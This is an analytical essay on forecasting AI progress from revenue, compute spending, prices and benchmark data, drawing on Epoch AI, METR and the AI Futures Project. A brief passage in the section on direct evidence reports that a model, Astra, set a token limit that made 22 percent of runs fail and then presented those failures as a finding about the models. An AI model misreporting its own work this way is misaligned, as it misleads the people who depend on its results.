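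If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by about the same dollar amount each quarter, so its percentage growth was already falling. Erdil also points to internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. From this evidence, Erdil estimated a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30 percent chance of ten years or less.

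So far, revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected. Erdil would have been surprised to see the industry's revenue keep doubling every year for eight years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. But less than two of the eight years have passed, and the internet boom lasted ten years.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, did a similar calculation in 2025 but put little trust in it. Greenblatt assumed that AI companies would have $20 billion in revenue that year, half of it from the US, and that AI adds ten times its developers' revenue to GDP. A 20 percent increase in US GDP, or $6 trillion, would then correspond to $600 billion of US revenue. If revenue tripled every year, the companies would reach that in early or mid-2029. If AI added only three times its developers' revenue to GDP, the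 20 percent increase would come about a year later.

Greenblatt gave roughly a 35 percent chance that revenue would grow at least exponentially all the way to that point before 2030. Greenblatt thinks such extrapolations show that very short timelines are plausible but don't rule out much longer ones. Revenue is ahead of this path so far. Tripling from $20 billion would give $60 billion for 2026, but Anthropic earned $33 billion in nine months and OpenAI projects about $35 billion for the year.

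Greenblatt and Erdil got similar dates when they assumed constant growth, and they disagreed mainly about whether growth will slow. Greenblatt thought AI might avoid the usual slowdown because its revenue grows mostly through better technology. Erdil expected the slowdown by default, unless AI automated enough of the economy to speed up investment in everything AI needs, including chips. More years of revenue data will help settle this, but can't alone show why growth continues or stops.

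### New capability or wider use

Revenue can triple annually for several years without any improvement in the technology. Suppose a model never improves, and customers use it for 3 percent of the work it can do in year one, 10 percent in year two and 30 percent in year three. Its revenue roughly triples each year. It could triple again in year four, when use would reach 90 percent, but not in year five, because use can't exceed 100 percent.

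You and Bye suggest that coding agents may explain the jump in revenue in 2026. The agents became good enough for many customers around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and revenue rose as people adopted them. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023, then growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Growth can continue as long as each new advance opens a new market, but it will slow even while the models improve if most customers who want AI already have it.

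Revenue can grow quickly while capability barely improves. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but the best public ECI score rose by less than 1 point between mid-May and mid-August. Fable 5, the newest model, accounted for only a small share of Ramp customers' July spending on Anthropic models, so much of the growth must have come from wider use of cheaper models, though those models had also improved over the previous year.

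Price cuts had a smaller effect. According to Nolan, contractual discounts and price reductions on new models lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage and no price cuts, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47. Lower prices therefore don't explain why growth slowed from 144 percent. They probably also increased usage, which would make their net effect even smaller.

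### Revenue per unit of computing power

A developer can also earn more by using more chips to serve customers. Its revenue is the product of three things:

revenue = computing power × share used for customers × revenue per unit of that power

A company that raises the customers' share from 30 to 60 percent doubles its revenue, even if nothing else changes. It can't double the share again, because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

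The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this reasoning to question Larsen's first premise. He argued that Anthropic's computing power would roughly triple in 2027, so revenue could grow tenfold only if the company earned about three times as much from each unit. In the past, Anthropic had grown largely by giving customers more of its computing power.

Anthropic's accounts show that revenue per dollar of computing spending can rise quickly for a while. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was 4.8 times as high, according to MarketWatch. For each dollar of that spending, Anthropic earned about $0.67 in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.70 a year later. Erdil had found in 2025 that the industry's revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT's release and saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise, but Anthropic's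 revenue has since grown much faster than its computing spending.

Repeating this for two more years would be much harder. If spending on computing power grew fourfold a year and revenue tenfold, Anthropic would have to earn $4.25 per dollar spent on computing in 2027 and $10.60 in 2028. Computing power would cost only 9 percent of revenue in 2028, and any rival with a similar model could charge far less and still make a profit.

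More efficient software and chips would help. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. That would provide much of the 2.5-fold yearly gain that tenfold growth requires, but only if prices stayed the same, and competition has been pushing them down.

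### A model that links revenue to an Automated Coder

In August 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, added revenue to their forecasting model. They wanted to predict the arrival of an Automated Coder, defined as AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding. Their revenue method has three steps:

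1. Estimate how revenue rises with capability. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI.
2. Project capability. The model starts from an ECI of 161, rising by 15 points a year, and the rate can change if data centres grow more slowly or AI speeds up research.
3. Guess how much the leading company will be earning when an Automated Coder first exists, and read off the date.

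The first two inputs, taken literally, give tenfold growth a year. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown and uses a current rate of five- to sevenfold. Sixfold growth corresponds to a tenfold rise in revenue for every 19 ECI points. The table applies that rate to Anthropic's $65 billion run rate at the end of July 2026, with three illustrative guesses for the last step.

| Revenue when an Automated Coder arrives | Date | ECI on that date |
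| --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | June 2027 | 174 |
| $1 trillion | early 2028 | 184 |
| $10 trillion | May 2029 | 203 |

The date shifts by two years depending on the guess about revenue, and past data can't settle which guess is right because no company has had an Automated Coder. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. It also acknowledges that its revenue method leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers, though it tried to allow for both when it chose its growth rate. Anthropic's third-quarter growth pace of 4.6-fold was slightly below the project's range, which would make the dates later if it lasted.

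The project combines the revenue method with one based on programmers' speed and another based on METR's time horizons. With one author's estimates, the combined model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. That author lowered that figure to 60 percent to allow for factors the model leaves out.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

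### A projection that came true early

Early in 2026, Epoch AI projected when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's. It fitted an exponential curve to each company's annualized revenue from the time that revenue first reached $1 billion. Anthropic's grew 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. At those rates, the two curves would cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90 percent interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

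Anthropic's revenue run rate overtook OpenAI's around the start of April. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March. Anthropic's had more than tripled from $9 billion by then, so each company was at about $27 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion by May. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion.

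| | Projected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the crossover | August 2026 | about April 2026 |
| Run rate at the crossover | $43 billion | about $27 billion |
| OpenAI's run rate in August | about $43 billion | over $40 billion |

Anthropic was ahead in the second quarter even after adjusting for the accounting difference. Raising OpenAI's revenue by 40 percent, the gap between its two September figures, gives $9.4 billion, still less than Anthropic's. The accounting difference could change the date of the crossover by a few weeks.

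The projection got the order of the two companies right and was nearly right about OpenAI, but it underestimated Anthropic's growth. The more cautious alternatives were less accurate. Epoch AI had found signs that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, and using that rate moved the crossover to December. A statistical comparison gave this version moderate support over the original. The companies' reported plans for 2026 assumed even slower growth, about 2.2-fold for OpenAI and at most fourfold for Anthropic. By May, Anthropic had exceeded its figure for the whole year.

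This success supports extrapolating revenue over a few months, but gives much less support to Larsen's extrapolation, which covers three years and a thousandfold increase. Anthropic's growth also slowed soon after the projection came true, so anyone who had raised their long-run growth forecast in response would have done so at the wrong time.

### What spending on computing power shows

Spending on computing power is risky because a company that buys too much can go bankrupt. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

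A company's spending reveals most about its beliefs when it commits the money before it has the revenue. In November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the project, much of it arranged before revenue jumped in 2026. The plan made sense only if Anthropic expected to grow several times over. The loans show that lenders thought they would probably be repaid, but not that they expected AGI, since lenders don't share in the profits if AI transforms the economy.

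By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that only half of this is due before the end of 2030 and that the rest is spread out until 2045. The first half comes to about $105 billion a year. Computing and infrastructure make up more than half of Anthropic's expenses, so it would need revenue of up to about $210 billion a year to cover all its costs, roughly three times its present revenue. The commitments therefore show that Anthropic expects much more growth, but they would make sense even if it expected growth to stop far short of AGI.

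Anthropic could also survive a bad year. According to Nolan, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion in November. Its payments due by next September total $69.8 billion. As the company's reserves grow, a commitment of a given size becomes less risky and reveals less about what its leaders believe.

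Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, well above its projected revenue for the year. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was less than 60 percent of its revenue. OpenAI's higher spending relative to revenue doesn't show that it expected faster progress, because it may have been more willing to take risks or better able to raise money.

Low spending can mislead in the same way. In December 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic underestimated demand and that this would hurt the company. The accounts support this. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts, which it says cost significantly more than long-term ones. An outsider who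 took its earlier restraint as a sign of slow growth to come would have been wrong.

A company needs computing power both to serve customers and to develop better models, so its total spending mainly shows how much demand it expects. Spending on research would reveal more about the progress it expects. Epoch AI separates research spending from the cost of serving customers for Anthropic, but the figures come from projections that reporters obtained in December 2025, before revenue and spending rose sharply.

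## How to combine the signals into a forecast

Most prices, launches and spending plans are weak evidence about capability, but a forecaster can combine them by multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal. This works as long as the forecaster defines the question before weighing the signals and doesn't treat signals with the same cause as independent evidence.

### A procedure for updating

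1. Write down a question with a date, and name the source that will settle it.
2. Write down a starting probability and a likelihood ratio for each outcome that might occur.
3. Record what happens, including when an expected event doesn't occur.
4. Look for a known commercial cause. If it explains the observation, move the ratio towards 1.
5. Multiply the odds by the ratio.
6. Score the forecast when the date arrives.

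A suitable question might be whether any public model will score above 188 on the ECI by 11 November 2027. On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so reaching 188 would take a normal year's gain of 14 points. But Fable 5.2 was about six points above Epoch AI's trend line, which will reach only about 182 by the deadline. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 3 is therefore already allowing a fair chance that progress has sped up.

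Intermediate milestones help because they allow a forecast to be checked before its deadline. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 for lacking them, and tried to restate the prediction precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. For the ECI question, a milestone could be a score of 181 by May.

Writing down the ratios in advance also allows an arithmetic check. In the earlier example, a premium tier appears with probability 0.533 and raises the forecast to 37.5 percent, while its absence lowers the forecast to 28.6 percent. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the starting probability:

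0.533 × 37.5 + 0.467 × 28.6 = 33.3 percent

If the average is higher than the starting probability, the forecaster already expects, before seeing any evidence, to become more confident on balance, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

Removing the commercial causes of a signal often leaves very little evidence of technical progress. For example, OpenAI's stated savings explain about 30 percentage points of Luna's 80 percent price cut, and only that part is evidence of better engineering.

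The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 43 percent scores 0.18 if the event doesn't happen and 0.32 if it does.

A forecast with a range can also fail before its deadline. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach roughly 75 hours by December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but decided by early March that the forecast had been much too conservative.

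Scoring a whole scenario involves more judgement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. They concluded that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75 percent. Their first estimate would have been 75 percent if they had averaged the individual predictions instead of grouping them into categories first.

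### Several signals from one model

Suppose a forecaster who starts at 1 in 3 sees three signals in the same month. The ratios are invented.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Running probability if the signals are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premium tier | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| Price cut based on lower costs | 1.3 | 43.8% |
| Faster revenue growth | 1.5 | 53.9% |

The forecaster now puts the probability of fast progress at 54 percent. But if one new model caused all three signals, the forecaster should count them as one. A single likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds from 0.5 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent.

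Counting years gives the same answer. In a hypothetical set of 300 years, progress is fast in 100. A new model of this kind appears in 60 of the fast years and 80 of the other 200, and all three signals always appear with it. The forecaster therefore sees the three signals together in 140 years. Progress is fast in 60 of those 140 years, or 43 percent.

Scores are a poor way to catch this mistake. If the true probability is 43 percent, a forecast of 54 percent scores only about 0.012 points worse per question on average. Distinguishing that difference from luck would take roughly 320 similar forecasts, so the forecaster has to look for shared causes before updating.

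Forecasters could easily have double counted the launch of Fable 5.2 in November. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a lower price, output up to 30 percent faster and an even faster mode at $16 and $80. With the ECI record, these are four apparent signals from one model. Only the ECI score measures capability directly, so it should get nearly all the weight.

When the causes overlap only partly, as they often do, the forecaster can take the observations in order and ask how likely each one is, given those already counted. If the new model has a ratio of 1.5, a price cut that comes with it may add nothing. If sales of older models also speed up, that might justify a further ratio of 1.2, which would raise the forecast to 47 percent.

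*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives similar arrival dates for an Automated Coder based on time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of programmers. But all three methods rely on the same projection of how fast capability will grow, so if that projection is too slow, all three dates will be too late. The agreement between the dates mainly supports the estimate of how capable an Automated Coder has to be.

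### Ten observations and how to check them

The ratios below are rough judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones. The first eight rows refer to the ECI question, and the last two to whether AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause serious harm within a year.

| Observation | Direction | Rough ratio | Main alternative explanation | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer launches a tier at twice its usual price | Faster growth | 1 to 1.2 | A larger model or scarce chips | Compare its scores with those of cheaper models |
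| A new model matches an older one at half the price | Faster growth | 1.1 to 1.3 | A thinner margin | Compare the price cut with the stated saving |
| Revenue growth speeds up for two quarters | Faster growth | 1.2 to 1.5 | Wider use of existing models | Find the share spent on models less than six months old |
| A new ECI record falls above the 90 percent prediction interval | Faster growth | 2 to 3 | An error in one model's score | Look at other tests and the next release |
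| An outside evaluator with internal data finds faster progress | Faster growth | 3 to 5 | An unusually slow earlier period | Repeat the study at another developer |
| No developer sets an ECI record for six months | Slower growth | 0.4 to 0.6 | A testing rule or a chip shortage | See whether the delayed models return to the trend |
| Cloud companies cut spending on data centres | Slower growth | 0.7 to 0.9 | Difficulty raising money | See whether rental prices for AI chips hold up |
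| Customers move to cheaper models | Slower growth | 0.9 to 1 | Tasks that don't need the best model | Track spending on the hardest tasks |
| A developer restricts its own staff's use of a model, citing danger | Higher risk | 1.5 to 3 | An unrelated security failure | Look for independent tests of the dangerous ability |
| Serious cyberattacks don't increase in the year after open-weight models become good at hacking | Lower risk | 0.6 to 0.8 | Attacks that nobody has detected | Compare insurance claims and incident records |

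The revenue row has a low ratio because usage can grow quickly by itself. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled. If spending per user stayed the same, that would double revenue without any improvement in the models.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year. If lenders became nervous, these companies might have to cut data-centre spending even if AI models kept improving on schedule. The press would probably report the cut as a sign that AI had stalled.

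Demand for cheap models is even weaker evidence of a slowdown. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. As models improve, cheap ones can do more tasks, so fast progress may itself lead customers to switch to them.

### What moved forecasters in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

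| Reason given in April | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- |
| METR's revised time horizon data, which showed a faster trend | Direct test |
| New results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | Direct test |
| A doubling time of 4 or 4.5 months instead of 5.5 | Direct test |
| A lower bar for an Automated Coder, because Opus 4.6 was impressive | Judgement about a public model |
| Annualized revenue above $2.5 billion for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nine months after its release | Commercial |
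| Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth, which had continued into the $10 billion range | Commercial |
| Progress at about 65 percent of AI 2027's pace | Score of an earlier forecast |
| Company researchers who stood by their forecasts of automated AI research | Insiders' opinions |

Only the first four reasons led to changes in the forecasting model's data or settings. The forecasters thought the growing popularity of coding agents might reflect an even bigger shift than the test results did, but they didn't quantify this.

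Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. That is a reduction of about 1.6 doublings, so with a four-month doubling time it brings the date forward by about six months. On this simple calculation, about a third of his shift comes from an impression of one model.

The November update went much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

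Their biggest source was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which relied on internal data. From it, they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They updated their forecast by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which is a way to apply Bayes' rule. The median date among those futures was February 2027. Such futures were very unlikely under the model, so this result depends on a small and unusual subset of the simulations. They also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

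Revenue had been one of the three main methods in August, but none of the methods listed in November uses prices or revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had just slowed from 144 to 47 percent, so a forecaster who relied on revenue might have moved the date back in the same month that internal data led this group to bring it forward.

The November methods also share sources. The surveys of staff productivity, the figures on how much research Anthropic has automated and METR's estimate all depend on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong together.

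The METR assessment should have changed people's forecasts by different amounts, depending on what those forecasts already took into account. Mowshowitz changed his only slightly, partly because Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so the assessment gave him more reason to change his forecast.

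### How direct evidence compares

Direct measurements are better than commercial signals at showing what models can do, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty about dates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

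Converting a time horizon into a date for full automation is much harder. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, changing one assumption about whether the horizon's growth speeds up can move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, rough estimates of how much AI speeds up work would narrow the range. Its simpler model doesn't use time horizons and has a median date of 2032 for automating 99 percent of AI research and development.

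Estimates of the speed-up have their own problems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂(19 / (speed-up − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a forecast date 21 months later, in May 2028. But a METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average speed-up of 4. With the same doubling time, a speed-up of 4 moves the forecast to September 2027, and a speed-up of 1.04 moves it to spring 2030.

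The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up for programmers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Without that correction, they would have treated one unusually good model as evidence of a lasting change in the trend.

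Tests on open-ended work give a less optimistic picture. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added longer, messier tasks, including one that asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

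Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, but the result should still lower the probability a forecast gives to AI soon doing whole research projects alone.

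Epoch AI also tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

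Companies' own data can differ sharply from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. An estimate based on ECI scores put the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The gap falls to 33-fold when both estimates are for the same models.

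Impossible tasks could account for part of that gap, an objection Naam addresses. If 15 percent of real requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing files, an agent has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Agents may be that reliable only on very short tasks.

### When a commercial signal adds something

Commercial signals can show that flawed work is still useful. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and an AI's draft takes two and a half hours to check and fix. The draft would fail a test that requires finished work, but the customer saves an hour and a half and may keep paying. This made Claude Code's revenue useful evidence in April, because METR's tasks are tidier than most of the work customers gave the agent.

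Commercial signals also help when tests no longer have problems hard enough to distinguish between models, because customers can keep comparing models on work of any length. If businesses paid five times as much for one model as for another with the same test scores, and were still paying that much six months later, the tests would probably be missing a difference between them.

For risk, the most useful commercial figure is often the price of completing a dangerous task. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A year later, the same attack would cost about $600 if its price fell at Zhu's hedonic rate, or $77 at Roodman and Bye's. A test of ability alone would give the same result at all three prices,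 but far more people could afford to attack many targets at $77 than at $1,000.
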